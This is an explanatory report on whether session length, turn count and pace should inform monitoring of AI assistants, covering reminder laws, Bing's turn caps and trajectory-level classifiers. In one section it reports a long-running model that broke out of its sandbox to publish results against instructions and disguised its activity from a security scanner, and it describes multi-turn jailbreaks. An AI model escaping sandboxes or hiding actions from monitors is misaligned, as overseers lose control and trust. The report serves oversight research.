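# Elapsed time, turn count and speed as signals for monitoring AI assistants

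## What a monitor can know about a session's length and speed

Companies that run AI assistants check conversations for harm as they happen, mostly using software. A monitor is a system, often a language model, that reads a session and can flag it, pause it or pass it to a human reviewer. A session is one continuous conversation, or one run of an AI agent (an assistant that takes actions such as editing files and running commands), from its first message to its end or to a long pause. Monitors work mostly from text, but the company also knows how long each session has run, how many turns it has had and how fast it is moving. People who build and regulate assistants disagree about whether oversight should take these facts into account. One difficulty is that "long" and "fast" each have several meanings, so a session can be long or fast in one sense but not in another.

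Suppose a woman opens a chat at seven in the evening to talk through a quarrel with her brother, and closes it at half past eleven. She sends 150 messages and gets a reply to each. She stops for seventy minutes to eat, and at one point she pastes in 7,500 words of old emails. The elapsed time is four and a half hours. The turn count is 150, since a turn is one user message with the assistant's reply. Length can also be measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, each worth about three quarters of an English word. At 600 tokens a turn, the total would be roughly 100,000, a tenth of them from the emails. Her pace was 33 turns an hour including dinner and 45 without it. If the company's software ends a session after an hour of silence, it would record two shorter sessions instead of one long one.

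### Why the counters disagree

Several ordinary events move the counters by different amounts.

| Event | Clock | Turn count | Text the model currently holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user leaves for 70 minutes | Rises by 70 minutes | No change | No change |
| The user pastes in 7,500 words | Barely moves | Rises by one | Rises by about 10,000 tokens |
| An agent shares its work among helpers | Rises more slowly than the work done | Depends on whose steps count | Splits among several models |
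| Software summarises the history | Rises a little | No change | Falls sharply |
| The user starts a new chat on the same subject | Back to zero | Back to zero | Back to zero |

Pauses are the main reason elapsed time differs from the other measures. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied logs from 13.5 million agent sessions on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in the United States during one week of June 2026. In sessions with more than one user prompt, waiting for the user took up a median of 80.1 per cent of the elapsed time. Elapsed time therefore mostly measures how long people took to come back. Subtracting idle time is of limited help, because the log shows the same gap whether the user is reading a reply closely or has gone to lunch.

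Turn counts are also ambiguous for agents. If an agent's turn is one step, meaning an action and its result, a single prompt can set off dozens of turns. The median Copilot session held three prompts but 15 calls to the model, and across all sessions agents started 87 per cent of the calls. Liu and colleagues instead use "turn" for a prompt plus everything the agent does in response. A 50-turn limit that is generous under their definition would be tight if each step counted as a turn.

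A session's token count depends on which tokens are counted. At each call the software sends the model the conversation so far, so a counter that adds up everything the model reads will count the early messages repeatedly. At the Copilot medians, 15 calls with 68,000 tokens of input each come to about a million tokens read, against fewer than 4,000 written. A counter can instead measure only the context, which is the text the model currently has in front of it, but that number can go down. When a session approaches the model's limit, the software replaces older messages with a summary. This happened in 7.8 per cent of Copilot sessions, which accounted for 44.2 per cent of all tokens, and the typical summary cut the input by 72.8 per cent. Some of the longest sessions can therefore look fairly short when measured by context, and a monitor that reads only the context gets the summary instead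 of the original messages.

Agents can also start sub-agents, which work on parts of a task at the same time, and users can run several agents side by side. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heaviest one per cent of daily users among the company's own staff routinely got over 60 hours of work out of their agents in a single day. Outside the company, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10 per cent of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Models can also be sped up. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as quickly from the same model. A threshold set in minutes will be out of date after a change like that, even though the work is the same.

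Opening a new chat resets every counter. If the woman had opened one at ten o'clock and pasted in a summary of the evening, the second session would have looked like the start of something. A company can use account identifiers to link sessions on its own products. This is harder when customers build their own software on its models. Anthropic says that it has "no reliable way" to link these customers' separate requests into sessions, so it cannot tell where a session begins or how long it lasts.

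Pace, the number of turns, requests or actions per unit of time, shares these problems and has another. In an agent session, it depends mainly on the computer systems involved. Liu and colleagues found that the 95th-percentile duration of failed terminal commands was 48 times that of successful ones, so an agent that has slowed down may be waiting for a command that will never finish. Failures also increase the step count: about 9 per cent of prompts led to loops of errors and retries, with a median of 36 model calls. The same researchers trained a small program to predict, each time an agent finished, whether the user would stay away for more than a minute. It used the elapsed time, the number of prompts so far, the earlier pauses and some other features. It scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so even the length of the user's next pause was only moderately predictable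 from this information.

### Whether a monitor sees the clock at all

A language model has no clock of its own. As *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains, a model could in principle estimate how long it has been writing from the number of tokens it has produced, but it has no such measure while it waits for the user. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which real time passed between messages. The models often failed to account for this time when deciding whether to use a tool, so they relied too much or too little on what they had looked up earlier.

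Turn counts are easier for models to handle than elapsed time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated the terms of a job. They closed nearly every deal when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was four to six minutes, their results often improved substantially if they were given the remaining time at each turn.

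These tests covered agents doing tasks, not monitors, but a language model used as a monitor has the same limitation. Given a bare transcript, it can count the turns, at least roughly, but it cannot measure the time between them. Engineers have to include timestamps in its input, or compute the elapsed time in ordinary software and give it the result. *ChronoState* (2026) uses the second method in a different setting, treating elapsed time as a variable that the surrounding system supplies.

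Other records include timing but not content. The Copilot logs, for example, contain timestamps, durations and token counts, but no prompts, code or replies. An analyst can use them to reconstruct the timing of millions of sessions but cannot tell whether any particular session caused harm.

### How long sessions run now

Most chats are short. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports a median of three exchanges in samples of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok conversations, and one for the search assistant Perplexity. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) found a median of three user messages in customer-service traffic, with a 95th percentile of ten. Chats are also short when measured in tokens. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that nearly 60 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, have fewer than 1,000 tokens. Any rule that starts at 50 or 100 turns therefore applies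 to a small minority of chats.

For agents, the best-known number comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. It is not the length of an agent run, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the variation between people, would move the horizons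 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change the doubling time. At a horizon of 27 hours, a user can now reasonably hand over a large amount of work in one go. OpenAI estimates that by May 2026 about a quarter of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request worth more than eight hours of human work.

Actual running times are much shorter, with a very long tail. The median Copilot session lasted 4.2 minutes, but the mean was 62.6 minutes because a few sessions stayed open for most of a day. One in ten lasted at least 178 minutes, so a rule that acted at 178 minutes would have affected about 1.35 million sessions in the week that Liu and colleagues studied. Many of those sessions were probably idle for most of that time. Working time without the pauses is even shorter. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works between a prompt and its next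 stop, and found a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Step counts also rise in heavy use, but less steeply than clock time. Between the median Copilot session and the 90th percentile, model calls rise about sevenfold, from 15 to 100, while duration rises more than fortyfold. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues released a record of their own daily work with coding agents, with about 350,000 model steps across roughly 4,300 sessions. That is about 80 steps per session, twice the Copilot average, which gives a monitor that reads every step a lot to read.

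### Terms for error and risk

Many monitors rely on a safety classifier, a model that scores a message or a conversation for a defined kind of harm, such as help with making a weapon. The company picks a threshold, and the monitor acts on scores above it. A false alarm is a flag on a harmless session. How much false alarms matter depends on the base rate, the share of all sessions that are harmful. When harm is very rare, even an accurate monitor can raise more false alarms than true ones.

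Drift is a change in the assistant's or the user's behaviour during a session. An assistant has drifted if it began the evening by asking what a user's brother might have meant and by eleven agrees with every accusation against him. So has a user who started with general questions about locks and moved on to asking about a particular neighbour's door.

The remaining two terms, hazard and cumulative risk, are easy to confuse. Hazard is the chance that the next turn fails, given that none has failed so far, where a failure might be a harmful answer or an action that nobody authorised. Cumulative risk is the chance that at least one turn in the session fails. If every turn has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the hazard is flat, but a session of 150 turns has about a 14 per cent chance of containing a failure. Long sessions can therefore be riskier simply because they have more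 turns, without any drift. Turn 140 is more suspect than turn 10 only if the hazard rises, and whether it does is an empirical question about assistants and users.

### Four uses of a timing signal

Oversight can use elapsed time, turn count and pace as timing signals in different ways. A hard limit ends or locks the session at a threshold. A limit of 100 turns would have cut the woman off two thirds of the way through her conversation, regardless of what she was writing, but she could have continued in a new chat.

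A scheduled action happens at a fixed point in a session without ending it. The usual example is a reminder, perhaps after three hours, that the user is talking to a machine and might take a break. Some laws on companion chatbots require such reminders. The software could also resend the assistant its instructions every fifty turns, which the user would not see.

A monitor can also combine timing with a safety classifier's output in a risk score. A count of 150 turns would not cross the threshold on its own, but it might push a borderline conversation over it. How much weight to give turn count is a statistical question, and the right weight could be zero.

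Timing can also determine when a session gets a closer review. For example, when a conversation reaches turn 50, a slower and more expensive monitor might read it from the beginning. The turn count only triggers the review, and any judgement about harm is then based on the text.

A hard limit needs stronger evidence than a trigger for closer reading, because a badly placed limit interrupts people who have done nothing wrong, while a badly placed trigger wastes computing power and exposes some harmless conversations to another check. A weak link between length and harm might well justify the extra reading, but it would be a poor reason to lock anyone out.

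### Four views

Some people want companies to use fixed limits and reminders based on elapsed time, because such rules are simple and outsiders can check whether a company follows them. Others want monitors to judge the content of the whole sequence of messages and actions instead of each one alone (trajectory-level monitoring), because a conversation's length harms nobody by itself. People who take a position between these two would weigh timing alongside content, according to how well it predicts harm. A fourth group wants companies to keep few records of when someone writes, because those records can reveal when that person sleeps and works. Keeping few records would limit a risk score that learns from past sessions more than a three-hour reminder, which needs only a running timer.

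## The case for fixed time limits and scheduled reminders

A fixed rule is the simplest way to use a timing signal. For example, everyone who has chatted for three hours gets the same notice, whatever the conversation is about. People can favour such a rule even if they think most long sessions are harmless, because the interruption is a minor inconvenience to most users and may help a few.

Outsiders can check a fixed rule without the company's cooperation. A regulator can open an account, keep a conversation going for three hours and see whether the notice appears. To check a safety classifier, the same regulator would need an agreed definition of harm, a large set of labelled conversations and the classifier's score for each, and would then have to decide how many mistakes were acceptable. A fixed rule also lets companies tell in advance whether they are complying.

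A timer also works without reading any messages. The woman who spent an evening writing about her brother may not want software to search hers for signs of distress. A timer applies to every user in the same way, so the notice doesn't suggest that she in particular has done something wrong. A user can sometimes get past a monitor that reads text by presenting a request as fiction, but wording has no effect on a timer. The user can avoid it only by stopping or opening a new chat, though opening a new chat is easy.

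Another argument for fixed limits is that a company may earn more the longer people stay, which makes it a poor judge of when they have had enough. A time limit or reminder interval set by law leaves the company less room to decide in its own favour. In Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), the Chinese law dean Chen Liang predicted that his country's new rules would move companies away from maximising immersion and engagement.

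### Microsoft's cap on Bing chat

The same arguments apply to hard limits, though these inconvenience users more. In February 2023, soon after opening a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine, Microsoft limited sessions to five turns and users to 50 turns a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that "very long chat sessions can confuse the underlying chat model". After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the user clicked a broom icon to clear the context.

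Microsoft's reason concerned the model, not the user's wellbeing. If a long context confuses the model, emptying the context removes the cause, whether the user was asking about recipes or about the chatbot's feelings. Turns also suited this purpose better than minutes, since idle time adds nothing to the context. The daily limit instead capped total use at the equivalent of ten full sessions, because starting a new topic reset the session count but not the daily one.

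Microsoft defended the limits with its own data, writing that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about one per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure is little help in judging a cap of five turns, which is ten messages if each reply counts as one. Conversations of between ten and 50 messages would also have reached the cap, and Microsoft did not say how many there were.

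The following Tuesday, Microsoft raised the cap from five turns to six, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported. According to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023), it later rose to 15, and by 25 March to 20 turns a session and 200 a day. Microsoft may have been relaxing an emergency limit as it gained confidence in the product, or the first number may have had little basis, or both. The episode shows how quickly a company can impose a fixed limit on everyone, without retraining a model or building a classifier.

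Even this short rule caused confusion. Both outlets said the original daily limit was 50 sessions, which would have allowed 250 turns, but Microsoft had written 50 turns.

### Break reminders in ChatGPT

OpenAI chose a much milder measure. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), it announced that users would start to see "gentle reminders during long sessions to encourage breaks". The pop-up told users that they had been chatting for a while and asked whether this was a good time to stop. Users could carry on with a single click on "Keep chatting", and the other button was marked "This was helpful".

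This reminder was for the user's benefit. In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that an update earlier in the year had made its model too agreeable, and that GPT-4o had in rare cases failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* soon confirmed that the reminders had gone to all users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* listed them alongside wider access to crisis hotlines and the rerouting of sensitive conversations to safer models. Those other measures depended on what the user had written.

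OpenAI's announcement gave no threshold. The company said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appeared so that they felt natural. That may well make them less annoying, but it gives up the main advantage of a fixed rule, which is that people can check whether it is being followed. Someone who chats for two hours and sees no pop-up cannot tell whether the reminder failed or was not yet due. An outsider also cannot rule out that the timing depends on something other than time.

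### Anthropic's long-conversation reminder

Anthropic's reminder goes to the assistant instead of the user. Every conversation with Claude, the company's assistant, begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see in the chat. In the versions it published in October 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations" and said it might therefore add reminders, in special tags, to the end of the user's message. Claude was to follow them if they were relevant and otherwise continue as normal.

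The reminder comes at the end of the user's latest message, so it is the last thing the model reads before it replies, whereas by the hundredth turn the system prompt may be tens of thousands of tokens back, behind everything the user and the assistant have written since. The user does not write the reminder, and the chat window does not show it.

Some users found the reminder anyway, because it showed up in the display of Claude's reasoning, which users can open and read, as Fitzgerald explained in *The Long Conversation Problem*. The text he quoted included instructions never to begin a reply by praising an idea, to point out flaws in dubious theories, and to look out for signs of mania, psychosis or loss of attachment with reality. Fitzgerald complained that a collaborator turned into a critic halfway through a piece of work, and that the reminder made a conversation's length grounds for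 suspicion in itself. It appeared several times while he was working on his article criticising it. One user he quoted said every long conversation had ended up as a discussion of the reminders.

This is an opinion piece built on individual complaints, and it cannot show how common or serious these experiences were. But part of the complaint follows from the design. A reminder triggered by conversation length will reach someone editing a novel as readily as someone losing touch with reality. Treating them alike is an advantage only when the action is mild enough to suit everyone, such as a break notice, which can go to both without much harm. An instruction to be more critical and to watch for psychosis changes how the assistant treats the novelist, who has given no cause for it.

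The reminder may also have done more than help Claude remember its instructions, which was its stated purpose. The passage on mania and psychosis was also in the October 2025 system prompts, so repeating it fitted that purpose. But the passages on praise and on criticising theories were missing from the prompts for two of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the reminder still had the wording that Fitzgerald quoted, those models received new instructions partway through a conversation, and a sudden change of tone would be expected.

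Fitzgerald wanted Anthropic to suspend the feature and keep safety measures out of users' sight. He also asked for clear information and explicit consent before any change in the assistant's behaviour, which is hard to provide while hiding the measures. The case for fixed rules supports the request for information and consent, but not the request to hide safety measures. Users could object to the reminder because they could read it, and nobody outside the company can check a rule whose effects are invisible.

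Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page with the prompts in English, has versions dated 30 October and 9 November 2026, and both list the long-conversation reminder among those still in use. Anthropic no longer mentions forgetting and now writes that the reminder "helps Claude keep its instructions over long conversations". The reminder is still added to the user's message, where users could fake one, so Anthropic tells Claude to be cautious about tagged text there. Anthropic also tells Claude that genuine reminders never reduce its restrictions.

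These prompts do not give the text of the reminder or the length at which it appears. Anthropic's *System prompts* also explains that the published version applies to some chats with web search turned off, and that the company does not publish the others. Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a user blog written in the voice of an AI persona, reported new complaints in 2026 and claimed that either a length threshold or a classifier's flag can trigger the reminder. This is weak evidence, but it fits Anthropic's general statement that it may send reminders "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". If the claim is right, the reminder depends partly on a conversation's content, despite being named for its length.

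Claude has also suggested that users stop when no known rule called for it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (May 2026) reported in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* that hundreds of people on Reddit had encountered this behaviour, and that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to understand it fully. With a published timer, users could at least look up why they had received the advice.

### Reminder laws in the United States

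Several US states now require what OpenAI does by choice. Their laws cover companion chatbots, roughly systems that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. According to MultiState's June 2026 survey, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, operators in New York, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island must remind all users every three hours that they are talking to AI. California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require the three-hour reminder only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

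MultiState counts twelve states for the first half of 2026 but names only eleven, one of which, California, passed its law in 2025. The missing state may belong to a separate category on MultiState's map, for hourly reminders to minors only, since none of the eleven does. At the time of the survey, a bill in Hawaii was awaiting the governor's signature, and Arizona's governor had just vetoed one.

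*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) sets out the wording of three of these laws, which differ more in their details than in their intervals. California's, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to notify any user who would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. It requires timed reminders only for users the operator knows are minors, who must be told every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Oregon's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same reminder. Washington's takes effect on the same day and requires a notice whether or not anyone would be misled. Operators must give it when an interaction begins and then at least every three hours, or every hour for minors. The law does not include advice to take a break.

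A reminder that the chatbot is a machine is easier to defend than advice to take a break, because it is true in every session and implies nothing about the user. Advice to take a break assumes that the person has been there too long, which is only a guess, though often a fair one after three hours. Either message may not change what people do, especially by the fifth time they see it.

All of these laws exclude many kinds of system. Most exempt customer service, business software and research tools, so a coding agent can usually run all night without issuing a reminder. It is less clear whether they cover general-purpose assistants. Gluck thinks that California's and Washington's definitions, which depend on what a system is capable of, may cover tutors and ordinary assistants even if companionship is not their main purpose. Oregon's narrower definition covers systems that remember earlier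 conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue. The woman's assistant could therefore count as a companion chatbot in Washington but not in Oregon.

### China's two-hour reminder

China's rules on "human-like interaction services" took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025), the December 2025 draft required providers to tell users that they were dealing with AI at login and every two hours, or when there were signs of overdependence. The final text keeps the two-hour interval but changes the message. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, gives the rule in Article 18. For every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user, in the chat or in a pop-up, to pay attention to the time spent.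 If the provider finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must separately remind the user that the content comes from AI.

Another law firm's English summary, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), instead lists the two-hour notice among the steps a provider must take once a user shows signs of dependence. Under that reading, most users would never see the notice, and the provider would have to assess each user before starting the timer. The unconditional reading is more likely to be right, because City-Yuwa translated the whole article and the sentence on two hours has no such condition, while Latham & Watkins condensed the article into a few lines of a table.

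The Chinese measures, like the American laws, have a narrow scope. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, and they exclude customer service, work assistants and education without such interaction. Besides reminders, providers must offer a minor mode with settings such as limits on usage time, though City-Yuwa's translation gives no figure for the limit.

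Enforcement also differs. In California, Oregon and Washington, individuals can sue. In China, if a provider refuses to correct a violation, the authorities can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about 1,500 to 15,000 US dollars, according to Latham & Watkins). The maximum doubles when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. A large company could easily pay these fines, but the authorities can also order it to stop offering the service.

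| Place | Adults | Minors | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | This is AI |
| California, Oregon (from January 2027) | No timed reminder | Every 3 hours | This is AI; take a break |
| Idaho, Nebraska | No timed reminder | Every 3 hours | This is AI |
| Connecticut | Every 3 hours | Every hour | This is AI |
| Washington (from January 2027) | At the start, then every 3 hours | At the start, then every hour | This is AI |
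| China | Every 2 hours | Every 2 hours, plus a minor mode | Watch the time spent |

### When the clock restarts

A rule that sets a time interval also needs to define what the interval measures. California's law applies to "continuing" interactions, and Gluck points out that it is unclear what counts as continuous use or how long a pause must be to reset the requirement. Washington's law uses "continued interaction" for users in general and "continuous interaction" for minors, and the difference may or may not be deliberate. Oregon requires a reminder every three hours "of interaction", which could mean total time, perhaps even across several sessions. China's measures refer to continuous use, but none of their 32 articles defines it.

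Suppose the woman from the earlier example lives in Washington in 2027, and her assistant counts as a companion chatbot. She starts at seven, eats from 8.15 to 9.25 and closes the chat at 11.30. If the law is read as counting her dinner break, her three-hour reminder comes at ten. If the clock stops while she is away, the reminder comes at 11.10. If a pause of more than an hour restarts the clock, the reminder isn't due until 12.25, after she has left, so she gets only the notices at the start of each interaction. Under China's two-hour rule, a clock that runs through dinner produces reminders at nine, while she is eating, and at eleven. A clock that stops for dinner produces one at 10.10, and a clock that restarts afterwards produces one at 11.25.

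A dinner break is an easy case for deciding whether an interaction has continued. It is harder to decide when a user opens a new chat every hour, switches between two characters on the same platform, or leaves the window open overnight without typing. Companion chatbots can also send messages unprompted, and if one asks how dinner is going, it is unclear whether the interaction has continued while the user was away. An operator that wants to show few reminders can choose a definition of continued interaction that requires fewer of them, and could defend that choice under most of these laws.

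This weakens the claim that outsiders can easily check a fixed rule. The regulator's test still works for someone who types steadily for three hours, since every reading of "continuing" then gives the same answer, but on an evening like the woman's, a missing reminder could be either a violation or the result of a different reading. Legislators could fix most of this with one sentence, for example by stating that an interaction ends after an hour without a message from the user, and that starting a new chat does not end it. Someone would still have to choose the length of that reset period, since a short one makes the reminder easy to avoid and a long one interrupts people who have only just come back.

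### Where the reminder laws still depend on content

A timer sometimes does need private information. An hourly reminder for minors, for example, requires the operator to know which users are minors. California's law applies only when the operator actually knows that a user is a minor, while Washington's also covers chatbots directed at minors. Oregon's law applies when the operator has "reason to believe" that a user is a minor, which Gluck thinks probably obliges companies to act on behavioural or contextual cues. A mention of tomorrow's maths test is such a cue, and software can find it only by reading the conversation. China's measures require providers to collect users' ages at registration and to take effective steps to identify minors.

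A company could avoid the problem by treating every user as a minor. Gluck expects that Washington's law may lead some operators to show hourly notices to all users. That would protect privacy, but adults would see about three times as many notices as the law requires.

No legislature in MultiState's survey relied on timers alone. All the enacted laws also require operators to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and to refer them to crisis services. Chinese providers must also step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact when they find that a user's life is in danger. These duties apply at any point in a chat, and operators can meet them only by monitoring what users write. A user who writes about suicide four minutes into a chat needs a response then, almost three hours before the first timed reminder.

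## The case for judging content and the whole trajectory instead

A timer can miss a user in crisis and interrupt one who is in no danger, so some people want monitors to judge content instead. They think harm comes from what the user or the assistant has said or done, and from where the session is heading. On this view, length matters only because a longer session gives more opportunity for harm, so a monitor that can read the session doesn't need to infer harm from its length.

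This view also rejects checking each message separately. A user who moves from general questions about locks to a particular neighbour's door may never send a message that looks alarming by itself. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines such sessions by three conditions: the session as a whole breaks the rules; every turn, scored alone, stays below the single-turn threshold; and at least one turn, scored together with everything before it, reaches the session threshold.

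A simple change can turn a classifier built for single messages into a trajectory-level monitor. *TRACE* (2026) does this with Llama Guard 3, a freely available safety classifier. After each reply, the software gives the classifier the whole conversation and instructs it to assess only the last message, taking into account how the user's requests are changing and what they are building towards. If the classifier flags the reply, the software replaces it with a refusal.

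Reading more of the sequence helps, though sometimes not by much. *AgentHazard* (2026) gave four such classifiers harmful agent tasks split into innocent-looking steps. None flagged more than 5 per cent of the tasks from the first step alone, and the best still flagged only 27 per cent when given all the steps together.

### Safety summaries in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes two changes. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to interpret ambiguous requests in light of what the user wrote earlier in the conversation, and it introduced safety summaries, which carry this kind of context from one conversation to another.

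Suppose a man tells ChatGPT one evening that he wants to hurt a former colleague. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note. The note covers only context that might matter in a rare, high-risk situation, so it should leave out his job and his taste in films. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time but has not said how long. The next day he opens a new chat and asks how to find out where someone lives. The system uses such notes only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, as this one is. ChatGPT can then consider his question alongside the threat, and refuse to give the details or try to calm him down.

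The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it may later try similar methods for biology and cyber security. They also remain available when the user opens a new chat, which resets every timing signal. Elapsed time still plays a small part in the design. OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists on how long the model should keep considering earlier context, presumably because a threat made yesterday matters more than one made last year.

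OpenAI reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 per cent in harm-to-others cases. Across several conversations, the improvements on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, were 39 and 52 per cent respectively. The single-conversation gains probably came more from the training than from the summaries, since the model already had the earlier messages in its context.

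OpenAI ran these tests internally on simulated conversations it designed to be difficult, so they don't show how often ChatGPT responds safely in ordinary use. OpenAI also doesn't give the rates of safe responses before and after the improvement. A 50 per cent improvement could be a rise from 40 to 60 per cent, which would leave 40 per cent of answers unsafe, or from 60 to 90 per cent, which would leave 10 per cent unsafe.

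OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. A factual error in a summary could make ChatGPT respond more cautiously to someone in a later chat because of something he never wrote. In everyday conversations, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the risk came from the broader context instead of an explicit request.

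### OpenAI's long-running model

An agent session may contain hundreds of actions and hardly any user messages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when staff began using a model built to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, about two months earlier.

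Many controls on agents work one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. The new model found ways around such controls. In one case, it was told to post some results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the rules of the benchmark it was working on called for publishing them on a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and then published the results. Earlier models had given up at that point.

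In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. A security scanner blocked the attempt, so the model disguised what the scanner had detected. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the overall outcome. A model that keeps trying can also learn what an approval system misses.

Elapsed time would have been a poor guide in either case, because an hour of work was not unusual for a model designed to run for much longer on legitimate problems. The text was far more informative, because in the second case the model explained, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. But this example favours the content view, since a monitor would have had less evidence if the model had not stated its purpose.

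OpenAI paused access because its existing tests had not captured this behaviour. It then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it grows, looking for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm therefore delays the session instead of ending it, though the delay could last all night if the user is asleep.

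OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later.

This is encouraging but thin evidence. OpenAI gives no counts, and it tested the safeguards on the kind of incident that had prompted them. The replays were imperfect because the model did not always attempt the same thing again. OpenAI also does not report how often the monitor paused harmless work, although it says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since tuned the system to interrupt less. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, if it had not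 timed out. That rating seems to reflect the result more than what the command would have done, which is odd for a system meant to judge trajectories.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of internal monitoring the company had in place by late October: probes of the model's internal activity, then a reviewing model, an investigating agent, automated investigation and finally a human response.

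### Classifiers that score a whole conversation

Academic and industry researchers have published more exact figures for classifiers that read whole conversations. They usually measure precision, which is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, and recall, which is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. One network turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A second network reads these lists in order, refers back to particular words where necessary, and scores the conversation. The order of the messages mattered. When the researchers averaged them instead, recall (the share of jailbreaks caught)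 fell from 92 to 76 per cent, and false alarms rose from 2.8 to 4.6 per cent of safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model given the same task, had a recall of 78 per cent.

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that looks for signs of self-harm or harm to others in simulated chats. A small classifier reads each message with all the previous turns, and a reasoning model checks anything it flags. Five psychologists supplied the correct answers.

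*PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) scores the shape of a conversation and ignores the meaning of individual messages. The software turns each message into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, so a conversation becomes a path. It then measures how long the path is, how directly it moves, whether it loops back, and when the sharpest jumps occur. In the experiment, one model attacked four others using Crescendo, a method that starts with innocent questions and escalates a little at each turn. A simple classifier then tried to predict from the path which attacks would succeed.

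| Classifier | What it had to tell apart | Share in the first group | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Jailbreaks from safe conversations | 42% | 96% | 92% |
| Areias and colleagues | Risky from safe mental-health chats | 66% | 92% | 92% |
| Ozmen and Majumdar | Successful from failed attacks, first six turns | 22% | 29–32% | 66–69% |

The precision figures depend heavily on the share of conversations that are harmful. In the jailbreak test that share was 42 per cent, far more than any company would expect among its users. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful and the detector's error rates stayed the same, then out of a million conversations it would catch 921 of the 1,000 harmful ones and raise about 28,000 false alarms. Its precision would be about 3 per cent, which is good enough only for choosing which conversations get a closer look.

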